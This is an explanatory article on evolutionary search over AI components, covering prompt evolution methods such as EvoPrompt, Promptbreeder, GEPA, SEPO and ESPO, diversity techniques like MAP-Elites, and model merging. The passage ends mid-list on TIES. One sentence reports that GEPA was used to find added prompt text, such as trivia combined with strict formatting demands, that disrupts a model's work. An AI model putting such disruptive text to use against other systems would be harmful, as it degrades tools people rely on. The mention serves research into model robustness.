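# Evolutionary search over prompts, merged models and neural architectures, and how far it leads towards open-ended AI development

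## How selection is applied to parts of an AI system

Evolutionary search finds good designs by making variants of existing ones, scoring them, keeping the better ones, and varying those again. The idea comes from Darwinian evolution, and engineers have long used it to design antennas, electronic circuits and robot controllers. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI systems. They evolve the prompt (the written instruction a language model receives), the recipe for merging several trained models into one, the architecture of a neural network (its layers and how they connect), and the code that turns a language model into an agent that can use tools.

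Evolutionary search takes most of its vocabulary from biology. A candidate is one variant under test, and a fitness function scores the candidate's behaviour. Mutation makes a new candidate by changing one parent, and crossover makes one by combining two or more. The candidates kept so far form the population, or archive, from which the search draws its parents. The search space is everything that mutation and crossover can produce. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the classical form, in which mutation and crossover are random. All the direction comes from selection, which gives higher-scoring candidates a better chance of becoming parents.

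### The loop on four prompts

Suppose someone wants a prompt that makes a language model better at arithmetic word problems. They collect twenty problems with known answers and define a prompt's fitness as the number of problems the model gets right with it. They write four starting prompts. After each generation, the two best prompts survive and two new ones replace the others. All the scores in this example are invented.

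| Generation | Prompt | Where it comes from | Score out of 20 | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: "Answer the question." | written by hand | 9 | no |
| 1 | B: "Work step by step, then answer." | written by hand | 13 | yes |
| 1 | C: "Reply with a number only." | written by hand | 7 | no |
| 1 | D: "Check the units, then answer." | written by hand | 11 | yes |
| 2 | B | kept from generation 1 | 13 | no |
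| 2 | D | kept from generation 1 | 11 | no |
| 2 | E: "Write each step on its own line, then answer." | mutation of B | 14 | yes |
| 2 | F: "Work step by step, check the units, then answer." | crossover of B and D | 16 | yes |

The main result of this example is prompt F, which combines two pieces of advice that arose separately and had each already proved useful. Independent sampling, such as generating a hundred unrelated prompts and keeping the best, would find this combination only if both pieces happened to appear in the same prompt. Prompt D was never the best in the population, so a stricter rule that kept only the top prompt would have discarded the advice about units.

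The money in this example is spent on rollouts. A rollout is one run of the model on one problem, including the scoring. The first generation takes 80 rollouts and the second takes another 40, since B and D already have scores. Twenty problems are too few to measure small differences reliably. If a prompt has a true success rate of 65%, its score will vary by about two problems from one test to the next through luck alone, so E's lead of one point over B is very weak evidence that E is better.

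### Why the loop needs no gradients

Developers usually train neural networks with gradients. A gradient gives, for each adjustable weight in the network, how much the score would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradients are very informative, but they exist only when the candidate consists of continuous numbers and every step in calculating the score from those numbers is differentiable.

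Gradient descent cannot directly optimise the wording of a prompt or the number of layers in a network, because neither can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Customers also cannot use it on a commercial model they reach only through an interface, because the provider does not share the weights. Mouret and Clune describe such cases as black-box problems, in which the search can learn only how well a candidate performs, which is all the information evolutionary search needs. Gradients would be available in principle for merging trained models, but Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, list practical reasons to do without them. A gradient-free search needs less memory, does not need the original training data, and can combine models trained for different objectives.

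Each evaluation in an evolutionary search yields only one score, whereas a gradient would give a direction for every weight. Mouret and Clune point out that the chance of hitting the best candidate by blind guessing typically shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, which makes guessing impractical in a large space. Evolution does better only if small changes to good candidates tend to produce other good candidates. Otherwise, the search stops at a local optimum, a candidate that every small change makes worse although a better one exists further away.

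### When language models write the mutations

Computer programs used to be hard to evolve because few small edits produced a useful program. A small change to one weight of a neural network usually changes its behaviour a little, but a random change to one character of a program usually breaks it. Prompts have a milder version of this problem, since a random word swap might turn prompt B into "Work step by window, then answer." Researchers in genetic programming, the branch of the field that evolves programs, designed small special-purpose languages in which random edits had a fair chance of making sense, but these languages also limited what evolution could produce.

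*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced random edits with edits written by a language model. The model had learned from "diffs", which record the changes programmers make to a file, and from the short messages explaining those changes. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", it writes a plausible edit.

Lehman and colleagues tested mutation by a language model on a short function that should add four bits and return the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in it, four misnamed variables and one wrong divisor, and measured how often a single mutation repaired everything. With random mutation, success fell exponentially as bugs were added, because every correct change had to happen by chance in the same step. With all five bugs, random mutation never succeeded in 100,000 trials. A small language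 model with 300 million parameters could repair all five at once. The test favours the model, since the records it learned from show programmers fixing misnamed variables, and the right answer was already known. Still, it isolates an ability that random mutation lacks, making several changes that only work together. Lehman and colleagues also found that general code models, given suitable instructions, outperformed the specially trained one. Later systems mostly show a language model a parent and its score and request a better version, or show it two parents and request a combination.

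Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, note that classical operators cost almost nothing, so a search could run through millions of candidates, whereas every edit by a language model costs money, and populations have shrunk to dozens or low hundreds. They also give a simple mathematical model of the benefit of these edits. Each candidate is a number x, which is also its score. Starting afresh means drawing x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mutation turns a parent x into μx plus random noise, so μ is the share of the parent's quality that survives the edit.

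Without crossover, if μ is below 1, the best score after n calls grows only like √(2 log n), up to a constant factor. This is the same rate as for independent draws with no inheritance, and by this formula a thousand draws reach about 3.7 and a million about 5.3. If μ is exactly 1, the best score grows in proportion to n, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Real fitness functions have a ceiling (20 out of 20 in the example above), so exponential growth should not be expected to last long. The threshold still applies, though. Inheritance helps when an edit preserves, on average, what the parent had achieved, and a language model that can read the parent is much more likely to make such an edit than a random process is.

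A search driven by a language model can lose variety even before selection removes any. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection and let language models mutate a program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result. They worded the request in 50 different ways and started from three programs, which made 150 chains. In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 distinct program structures and spent the rest of the time returning to old ones, often alternating between two versions. Classical random mutation visited about 143 structures under the same conditions. The wording of the request had a large and unpredictable effect. Asking for "exploratory modifications" gave 140 structures on average, while asking for "a small mutation" gave 1.7. Models explored more widely with step-by-step reasoning switched on than without it, although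 that comparison rests on single runs. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary code, because the programs were tiny, were written in a toy language for steering an agent around a grid, and were compared by form rather than behaviour.

### Keeping the population diverse

Eiben and Smith (2011), in *What is an EA*, describe evolution as two opposed forces. Mutation and recombination add variety and push towards novelty, while selection reduces variety and pushes towards quality. If selection reduces variety too early, the population fills up with near-copies of one decent candidate, and crossing two near-copies only produces another. This is called premature convergence. In the example, a few more generations could easily leave only four rewordings of prompt F. Abrantes and colleagues observed premature convergence in small networks that read handwritten digits. A plain genetic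 algorithm with crossover was ahead of the same algorithm without crossover until about step 12,000, but then settled on a worse solution.

One remedy is crowding, in which a new candidate competes for a place only against the candidates most similar to it. A slightly better step-by-step prompt can then replace another step-by-step prompt, but not the one about units.

Fitness sharing adjusts the score instead. In the explicit version, the designer defines a measure of similarity, and similar candidates split their fitness among themselves. The implicit version needs no such measure, because each test problem is worth one point, divided equally among the candidates that solve it. Suppose three near-identical prompts solve the same 15 problems, and a fourth solves only 7, including 5 that the other three fail. With sharing, each of the three earns a third of a point on 13 problems and a quarter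 on the 2 that all four solve, about 4.8 in total. The fourth earns 5 full points and two quarters, or 5.5, so it moves from last place to first.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced, builds diversity into the archive. The user picks a few features in which candidates should differ and divides each into ranges. For prompts, these could be length (short, medium, long) and the number of worked examples (none, one, several), which gives a grid of nine cells for the algorithm to fill.

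1. Generate some random candidates, measure the features and the fitness of each, and put each in its cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the fitter.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a new candidate from its occupant by mutation, crossover or both.
3. Measure the new candidate and find its cell. If the cell is empty, or the occupant scores lower, the new candidate moves in.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

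A short prompt that scores 12 therefore keeps its place as long as no other short prompt of its kind beats it, however well the long prompts do. Searches that keep the best candidate of each kind are called quality-diversity searches. The variety is useful in itself, and it can also lead to a better overall winner, because a candidate from one cell is sometimes the parent of the best candidate in a distant cell.

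The weak point of MAP-Elites is the choice of features that define its grid. In the digit experiment, Abrantes and colleagues laid out the grid by accuracy on odd digits and accuracy on even digits, so it reserved places for networks that were bad at both. Mouret (2018) acknowledges in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites also needs a great many evaluations, which is a problem when each one takes a lot of time or computation.

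Another way to keep more than one winner is to score candidates on several objectives and keep the scores separate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Suppose prompts are scored on accuracy and brevity. A 40-word prompt that gets 16 answers right and a 12-word prompt that gets 14 right are both on the front. A 25-word prompt that gets 13 right is not, because the 12-word prompt is shorter and more accurate. A MAP-Elites grid would still keep the 25-word prompt if it were the best of its length. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) lists some current systems built on language models that use MAP-Elites, some that use a Pareto front and some that use "islands", separate populations that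 evolve side by side.

How much diversity a search needs is not well settled, despite the many remedies for losing it. Brandenberger and colleagues prove that diversity can be indispensable, though only for one puzzle, chosen to make memory matter. The search must discover n hidden bits by collecting equations about them and combining pairs of equations. If it can store only w equations at a time, the number of queries it needs grows like w + 2^(n−w). For 30 hidden bits, ignoring constant factors, that is about 30 queries with room for 30 equations and about a million with room for 10.

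In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary searches and got a different result. They ran the same simple loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, producing ten new candidates in each of 30 generations and drawing parents from the top fifth of the population. The novelty of a model's candidates did not predict how good its final result was. The successful models made frequent small improvements close to what already worked, and novelty helped only while the search stayed near those solutions. The two findings are compatible because a search can't recombine candidates it has discarded, but unusual candidates are useful only if later ones can build on them.

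### What people evolve, and what it costs

The same loop works for every object named at the start, but the resources needed to evaluate one candidate differ widely. Prompts need the least, because the model already exists and scoring takes only a batch of calls to it. The whole study by Zhang and colleagues, which included prompts among its tasks, produced 72,000 candidates for about $500, or less than a cent each. A merge recipe (the settings that determine how the weights or layers of several models combine) requires no training, but testing it means building the merged model, loading it onto suitable hardware and running it. A new architecture must be trained before it can be tested, so searches often use a proxy evaluation, a less demanding substitute such as training a tiny version. Agent code needs no training either, but a single task may take a long chain of model calls, and a reliable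 score takes many tasks.

In the prompt example, a person chose the goal, the twenty problems, the scoring rule, the starting prompts, the population size and when to stop. The search determined only which wordings survived. In some systems, the search also changes parts of its own procedure. According to *T-GADE* (2026), Promptbreeder evolves the instructions for mutating prompts along with the prompts. *EvoX* (2026) lets the strategy for choosing parents and edits change during the run, though the evaluator and the budget stay fixed. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, look ahead to systems that people only start and that then improve without them. Whether evolutionary search leads in that direction, towards a process that keeps producing new and learnable things with no end in view, depends on which parts of the loop people set in each system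 and which parts the search sets.

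## Evolving prompts

The first programs that used a language model to write prompts sampled them independently rather than evolving them. APE, which Yongchao Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, showed a model some inputs with their correct outputs and had it guess many instructions that could connect the two. In its basic form, APE then kept the instruction that scored best. In September 2023, two groups added inheritance within weeks of each other, so that new prompts were derived from earlier ones.

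EvoPrompt, by Qingyan Guo and colleagues, uses a language model to carry out the steps of two classical evolutionary algorithms in words. In the genetic-algorithm version, the program picks two parent prompts, favouring high scorers, and has the model combine them and then alter the result. From prompts B and D in the earlier example, the model might write prompt F and then change it to "Solve it in stages and confirm the units before answering." The best prompts among parents and children form the next generation.

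The other version uses differential evolution, an algorithm for lists of numbers. It builds a new candidate, a + F(b − c), by multiplying the difference between two members of the population by a constant F and adding the result to a third. Where b and c are equal, a stays the same. Sentences can't be subtracted, so EvoPrompt instructs the model to find the parts where two prompts differ, rewrite those parts, work them into the best prompt so far, and cross the result with the prompt it may replace. In B and D, the differing parts are "Work step by step" and "Check the units", while both contain "then answer", so that part isn't edited. The new prompt replaces the old one only if it scores higher. Guo and colleagues tested both versions on 31 datasets and reported gains of up to 25% over earlier prompts on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

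Promptbreeder, by Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind, pairs each task prompt with a mutation prompt, which contains instructions for changing the task prompt. In one step, the program picks two members of the population, scores both on a batch of training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. If the winner's task prompt is "Check the units, then answer." and its mutation prompt is "Make this instruction more concrete", the copy might read "Write the unit beside every number, then answer." In some steps the model also rewrites the mutation prompt, following a fixed instruction written by people, so mutation prompts that produce good task prompts spread along with them. With Google's PaLM 2-L model, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, against 80.2% for the best prompt from a rival optimiser, and 89% on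 a hate-speech classification task where a hand-written prompt scored 80%.

In both systems, the model that writes the next prompt gets no explanation of why the last one failed. If a prompt scores 13 out of 20, the text of the seven failed runs often shows what went wrong, but the score does not.

### How GEPA uses the record of a run

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) gives that text to the model that writes the mutation. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for systems that chain several model calls, each with its own prompt. One of their test systems answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. It searches, summarises what it found, writes a second search query to fill the gaps, and eventually answers. A candidate in GEPA is the full set of prompts for such a system, and the evolutionary search runs as follows.

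1. Divide the examples into a feedback set, which supplies material for mutations, and a Pareto set, which serves only for scoring. Score the starting candidate on the whole Pareto set.
2. Draw a parent from the pool of candidates and choose one of its prompts to change, taking the prompts in turn.
3. Run the parent on a minibatch of three examples from the feedback set, and keep the inputs, outputs, reasoning and scores.
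4. Show this material to a language model together with the current prompt, and ask for a better prompt. Put it into a copy of the parent.
5. Run the copy on the same three examples. If it does not beat its parent, discard it. If it does, add it to the pool and score it on the whole Pareto set.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of rollouts runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the Pareto set.

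The material in step 3 comes from two traces. The execution trace is what the system wrote while working. The evaluation trace is what the scoring procedure produced while computing the score, such as a compiler's error message for a program or, for the Wikipedia system, a list of the relevant articles that the searches have not yet found. Whoever sets up the search has to write the function that extracts this feedback, so GEPA requires more human input for each task than it would with a plain score.

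GEPA can change a prompt substantially. The prompt for the second search query began as a one-line instruction to write a query from the named inputs, and GEPA expanded it into a page of advice. According to the new prompt, the first search usually covers only part of the question, so the second query should target what is still missing rather than paraphrase the question. For example, if the first article gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the query should name the region. The prompt also includes a sample query about the population of Madeira in 2011, which looks like a leftover from a training question.

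The test in step 5 is weak because it uses only three examples. If parent and child each independently solve half of all examples, the child will still win about 34% of the time. The test is mainly useful for saving money, since it drops most of the bad edits after three rollouts, while scoring a candidate on the full Pareto set took 300 in most of the experiments.

### Choosing parents example by example

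The earlier Pareto front had two objectives, accuracy and brevity. GEPA instead treats each example in the Pareto set as a separate objective. Suppose the set has four examples and the pool has three prompts.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 3/4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

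GEPA first lists, for each task, the prompts with the best score on it. A and C tie for best on tasks 1 and 2, A alone is best on task 3, and B alone is best on task 4. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C from the lists. A remains on three lists and B on one, so their probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4.

C has the second-best average, twice B's, so a rule that kept the top two averages would keep C and discard B. But C solves nothing that A does not already solve, while B is the only prompt that solves task 4, and whatever it does differently there might be worth adding to A. The weakness of selecting by individual tasks is that each score usually comes from a single run, so B would receive a quarter of the mutations even if it had solved task 4 by luck.

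GEPA also has an optional form of crossover called merge. It combines two candidates that descend from a common ancestor, score at least as well as that ancestor on average, and have improved different prompts. If one candidate has a better search prompt and the other a better answer prompt, the merged candidate takes both. Where both lines of descent have changed the same prompt, it takes the version from the higher-scoring parent. This resembles the crossover that produced prompt F, except that merge copies whole prompts instead of having a model blend two texts. It therefore can't help a system that has only one prompt.

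### Results by model and task

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two other methods. One, MIPROv2, is a non-evolutionary prompt optimiser. It starts by writing 18 instructions and collecting 18 sets of worked examples for each prompt. It then uses Bayesian optimisation, choosing each combination to test with a statistical model of the scores so far. On each task, GEPA's rollout budget was within about 10% of MIPROv2's.

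GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) trains the model's weights by reinforcement learning and does not change the prompts. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

In the table below, HotpotQA is the Wikipedia question-answering task. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as mentioning a word at least three times, and the instructions in its test set do not appear in training. HoVer requires finding all the articles relevant to a claim. PUPA requires getting help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal details. Qwen3 8B is a small open model. GPT-4.1 mini is a commercial model whose weights are not public, so only the prompt optimisers could run on it.

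| Model and method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, starting prompts | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, GEPA with merge | 64.3 | 28.2 | 51.7 | 86.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, starting prompts | 38.0 | 47.8 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 52.7 |
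| GPT-4.1 mini, MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA | 69.0 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 94.5 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA with merge | 65.7 | 56.0 | 56.7 | 96.5 | 68.7 |

GEPA without merge beat MIPROv2 in all eight comparisons, by an average of 6.2 points with Qwen3 8B and 7.3 with GPT-4.1 mini. The paper's summary gives the lead as over 10%, but the gap was that large only on PUPA and, with GPT-4.1 mini, on HotpotQA. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), who present a competing optimiser in *SEPO* and had no reason to favour GEPA, also found it ahead of MIPROv2. On 14 tasks with equal budgets, it led by 4.2 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 5.1 with Qwen3 8B.

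Much of this advantage seems to come from how GEPA picks which candidate to mutate. When Agrawal and colleagues had it always mutate the one with the best average, Qwen3 8B's score fell from 61.3 to 54.9, about the same as with MIPROv2. The search typically made one early improvement, then used its remaining rollouts trying and failing to improve that candidate further. On IFBench, this version ended at 30.4, below the prompts it started from.

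Merge raised scores by an average of 1.7 points with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered them by 3.7 with Qwen3 8B, mostly because performance on IFBench collapsed. Agrawal and colleagues fixed the timing of the merges in advance for both models, and they suspect it did not suit the smaller one.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

GEPA is best known for the claim that it beat GRPO by up to 20 points with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. These two maxima come from different tasks. On HotpotQA, GEPA led by 19 points and used 6,438 rollouts against GRPO's 24,000, or 3.7 times fewer. On IFBench, it used 678 rollouts, 35 times fewer than GRPO, but led by 2.7 points, or about eight of the 294 test questions.

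GEPA also did very little evolving in the 678 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues report that it used 79 of them on feedback examples. The other 599 amount to about two passes over the 300 examples of the Pareto set, presumably one for the starting prompts and one for the winner. If so, the 35-fold figure comes from a single accepted edit, with no second generation. On HotpotQA, the same arithmetic gives 19 passes, so GEPA had accepted about 18 candidates by the time it found its best one.

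GRPO improved Qwen3 8B only slightly in these experiments. It raised the model's average score by 2.3 points, gained one point on HotpotQA, and finished slightly below the untrained model on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues trained it for 500 steps, with 12 answers to each of four questions per step, and tried several settings by hand. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and so takes much less memory than training all the weights. They tested full training only on a simplified version of HoVer with two searches, where GEPA kept a similar lead. On the other tasks, a larger or better-tuned training run might have narrowed the gap.

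The two methods also received different feedback. GEPA's included which articles a search had missed, while GRPO's was a single number per answer. This difference is central to Agrawal and colleagues' argument that a model can learn more from language than from a score, but it also means that the experiment cannot isolate the contribution of evolution. The rollout count, on the other hand, puts GEPA at a disadvantage, because its totals include scoring candidates on the Pareto set, while the 24,000 for GRPO covers only training.

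GEPA's average lead over GRPO shrank as the tests became broader. The July 2025 version of the paper covered the four tasks above and put GEPA 10 points ahead. The February 2026 version added two sets of mathematics problems, and the average lead across all six tasks fell to 6 points. On one of the new sets, AIME-2025, which comes from an American school competition, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%. So the evidence favours GEPA when a task depends on following a procedure that someone can explain in words, and it is weaker for hard mathematics.

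### Prompts that keep growing

GEPA's prompts tend to get longer, and its instructions encourage this. When GEPA requests a better prompt, it instructs the model to identify all niche and domain-specific facts about the task and include them, because the assistant may not have them later. Each edit can therefore add material, and because the acceptance test uses only the score, there is no reward for removing any.

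After 2,000 scored runs per task, Ma and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts averaged 1,324 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 230 for MIPROv2 and 236 for their own method, SEPO. Agrawal and colleagues had reported the reverse, with GEPA's prompts up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. The results probably differ because worked examples made up most of MIPROv2's prompts in the earlier tests, and a 230-token prompt has room for very few. Length matters because the user pays for the prompt again at every call. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GEPA's prompts took about twice as many tokens to use as SEPO's.

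Their records also suggest why prompts grow. In a word-sorting task, an edit to the output rules fixed 17 training examples but broke 6 others. The current errors alone don't show which ones the last edit caused, so a model given only those errors may well add another rule for both new and old ones. SEPO therefore shows the model which examples the last edit fixed and which it broke, and directs each edit to one part of the prompt. On a subset of five tasks, removing the step that picks this part lengthened the prompts from 228 to 450 tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. In the full comparison, SEPO beat GEPA by 3.1 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 with Qwen3 8B. However, results can vary widely between runs of such searches. On word sorting with Llama, GEPA averaged 39.3% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 18.3 points.

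Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, attribute the growth to too little evidence. GEPA uses about three examples per round, so it would need around 15 rounds for a 95% chance of encountering every recurring type of mistake. Until then, it patches whichever mistakes appear in its examples. In a task of classifying the mood of tweets, GEPA's prompt accumulated separate rules about sarcasm, the word "but", negation, emoji and rhetorical questions, reaching 1,279 characters and 68.6% accuracy. Their method, ESPO, first sorts all training errors into three to seven types. Its prompt for the same task had 774 characters and reached 74.8% accuracy.

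They also criticise how GEPA picks a winner, because comparing ten candidates on 30 examples is unreliable. At a true success rate of 70%, luck shifts a score on 30 examples by about 8 points. If ten equally good prompts had independent errors, the apparent winner would look about 13 points better than it was. The objection applies fully to anyone who runs GEPA on a few dozen examples, but less to the original experiments, most of which used 300 examples for selection, where luck shifts a score by under 3 points.

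As a remedy, ESPO draws 20 new sets from the same 30 examples, with repeats, and chooses the candidate prompt that wins most often. Resampling cannot add information about questions outside the 30, so it should mainly affect near-ties, which ESPO settles by choosing the shorter prompt. On the tweet task, the full method scored 74.8% with 20 sets and 73.8% with one, a difference well within the margin of error of about 4 points.

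Across seven tasks, Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 74.7% for ESPO and 70.9% for GEPA, with prompts of 1,004 and 1,878 characters respectively. When they limited prompt growth in GEPA, its prompts shrank by 38% and its average accuracy was almost unchanged, at 71.0%. So on average the extra length did not measurably reduce accuracy, and cutting it did not make GEPA as accurate as ESPO. The exception was HotpotQA, where the limit lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, which suggests that some of the long prompt there was useful.

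All these figures come from experiments in which Liu and colleagues deliberately started with bad prompts, such as one that told the model to refuse to answer, to see which methods could recover. Starting from a sensible prompt should give smaller gains, and probably smaller differences between methods. ESPO is also similar to the methods its paper criticises. It keeps a population of up to ten prompts, combines the best of them and discards the rest, so its results support improving diagnosis and selection within an evolutionary search.

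### Which training questions give a usable signal

Prompt search works well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain this by splitting the differences between measured scores into luck and real quality. Suppose N prompts each produce M answers to one question, and prompt n has a true success rate pₙ, with p̄ as the average rate. The expected variance of the measured scores is then

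(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is noise from the randomness of the answers, and it shrinks as M grows. The second term reflects the real difference between prompts, which selection depends on. For two prompts with true success rates of 60% and 40%, the first term is 0.12/M and the second is 0.01. The first is therefore twelve times as large as the second with one answer per prompt, and the two are equal with 12 answers per prompt.

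Averaging scores over more training questions reduces noise, but it can also hide differences between prompts. If one prompt succeeds 80% of the time on question A and 20% on question B, and another does the reverse, both average 50%, and a search that compares averages has no basis for choosing between them. GEPA avoids this problem when it selects parents, because it would keep both prompts as specialists. But it ultimately returns the single prompt with the best average, so the specialists help only if a later edit combines their strengths.

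Gao and colleagues found that prompts for IFBench differed clearly in quality, and that a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with others. On the AIME problems, the randomness of the answers outweighed the differences between prompts, and different prompts worked best on different problems. GEPA's results followed the same pattern. With a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, it raised the IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.1%, while the AIME 2025 score barely changed, from 47.0% to 46.9%.

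The p1 method selects the few training questions on which prompts differ most and trains on those alone. It uses reinforcement learning to improve a model that writes prompts, while the model that answers the questions stays fixed. Training on two problems from AIME 2024 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.0% to 54.0%, and on AIME 2026 from 54.4% to 62.2%. The resulting prompt also helped a larger model in the same family.

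This result depends on one lucky or well-chosen pair of problems. A second pair gave a gain of 3.1 points on AIME 2025, and with a smaller model the best gain was 1.4. Training on a single problem sometimes made results worse. On IFBench, where all the questions favour the same prompts, using fewer questions only lowered the score, which was 35.7% with four. Choosing the right questions is also not enough by itself. Gao and colleagues gave GEPA the same two AIME problems, first for feedback and then for selection, and it still did not improve.

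The two prompts they print suggest a reason. The p1 prompt is an instruction to write out raw thinking, including doubts, dead ends and backtracking. GEPA's contains a detailed rule about line segments of fixed length between the two axes of a graph, which would help with one kind of geometry problem and few others. Gao and colleagues conclude that GEPA tends to memorise its training set. That fits an optimiser instructed to supply niche facts, and memorising may be reasonable when future questions closely resemble the training questions.

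### What a prompt can change in a fixed model

A model's weights determine the probabilities it gives to the next token for any input. Prompt evolution changes the input but not the weights, so it can find only behaviour that the model would already show in response to some text. It can still improve performance a lot, because a model with a poor prompt can perform far below its capability.

The easiest gains come from correcting the format of the model's answers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 32B scored 15.0% on school mathematics with the weak starting prompt and 91.4% with ESPO's prompt. They attribute the jump to a mismatch in output format. The model could evidently already solve the problems, so the higher score doesn't show new mathematical ability.

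A prompt can also supply a procedure. Llama 3.1 8B sorted 58.2% of the word lists correctly with SEPO's prompt, but none with the plain starting prompt that Ma and colleagues used. One of the evolved prompts included instructions to copy the words exactly, sort them in a single pass, and not check the list again. A person writing a prompt by hand would probably have included an instruction to check the list, but checking sent this particular model into loops.

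Facts are harder to supply through a prompt. A prompt can state facts that came up in training, but it cannot include the answers to new questions. On university-level questions in computer science, economics and psychology, GEPA changed Llama's scores by +1.8, −3.0 and +2.6 points, which are small changes compared with the gains on sorting.

Reasoning lies somewhere in between. Each token a model writes takes another pass through its network, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. A prompt that makes the model think at length therefore gives it more computation for each answer, which probably explains part of p1's gain on competition problems. But if a model fails a problem under every prompt the search can produce, every pₙ is zero. Both terms of the variance are then zero too, so the problem gives selection no basis for preferring one prompt to another.

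Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for prompt text that harms a model's performance. They found additions, such as trivia combined with strict formatting demands, that disrupt the model's work without changing the task.

Evolved prompts may also fit one model too closely. Liu and colleagues say they reran every optimiser from scratch for each new model. Yet GEPA's HotpotQA prompt has exactly 2,845 characters for four models, which is hard to explain unless they reused one prompt. If they did, the prompt that raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 25.8% to 44.0% left the other three models 3.6 to 10.8 points below the scores listed for their starting prompts. Gao and colleagues observed better transfer, but between two models of the same family and with a prompt that gave general advice about how to think.

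A prompt affects a model only while it is in the input, where it takes up space and costs money on every call. To give a model an ability that no prompt can bring out, a search has to change the model's weights or add something outside the model, such as a tool.

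## Searching for ways to merge trained models

Merging creates a new model without further training by calculating each of its weights from the corresponding weights of existing models. These are usually fine-tuned models, which developers make by taking a general model, called the base, and continuing its training on narrower data, such as mathematics problems or Japanese text. Merging a model that is good at mathematics with one that is good at Japanese might produce one that can solve mathematics problems in Japanese.

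### Why weights can be combined

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a network that performs far worse than either. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so a neuron that responds to negation might be number 12 in one network and number 3,000 in the other, and averaging would blend unrelated neurons. Fine-tuned models of the same base avoid this problem because they start with the same neurons and fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. Neuron 12 therefore has much the same function in all of them. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, cite earlier evidence that merging models with a shared training history causes almost no loss of performance.

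Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced, works with the changes that fine-tuning made. Subtracting the base from a fine-tuned model gives that model's task vector, and the merge adds scaled task vectors to the base:

merged = base + Σ λᵢ × (modelᵢ − base)

Suppose each model has two weights instead of billions. The base is (1.0, 1.0), a mathematics model is (1.4, 1.0) and a Japanese model is (0.8, 1.5). The task vectors are (0.4, 0.0) for mathematics and (−0.2, 0.5) for Japanese. With λ = 1 for mathematics and λ = 0.5 for Japanese, the first merged weight is 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 and the second is 1.0 + 0.0 + 0.25 = 1.25. Setting λ = 0.5 for both gives a plain average of the two models.

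SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) combines two models at a time and ignores the base. It treats each model's weights as an arrow from zero and moves along the arc between the two arrows instead of the straight line. If Ω is the angle between models a and b, and t runs from 0 to 1, then

merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) × a + sin(tΩ) × b] / sin Ω

The two arrows in the example have lengths of 1.72 and 1.70. Their average is shorter, at 1.67, while the SLERP midpoint, (1.13, 1.28), has a length of 1.71. Models fine-tuned from the same base are often so close together that SLERP and averaging give nearly the same result.

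In the example, the mathematics model raised the first weight by 0.4 and the Japanese model lowered it by 0.2. Task arithmetic adds the two changes, so they partly cancel. TIES, by Prateek Yadav and colleagues, keeps the larger change and discards the other.

1. Trim each task vector, keeping only its largest changes and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes from all parents and note the sign of the total.
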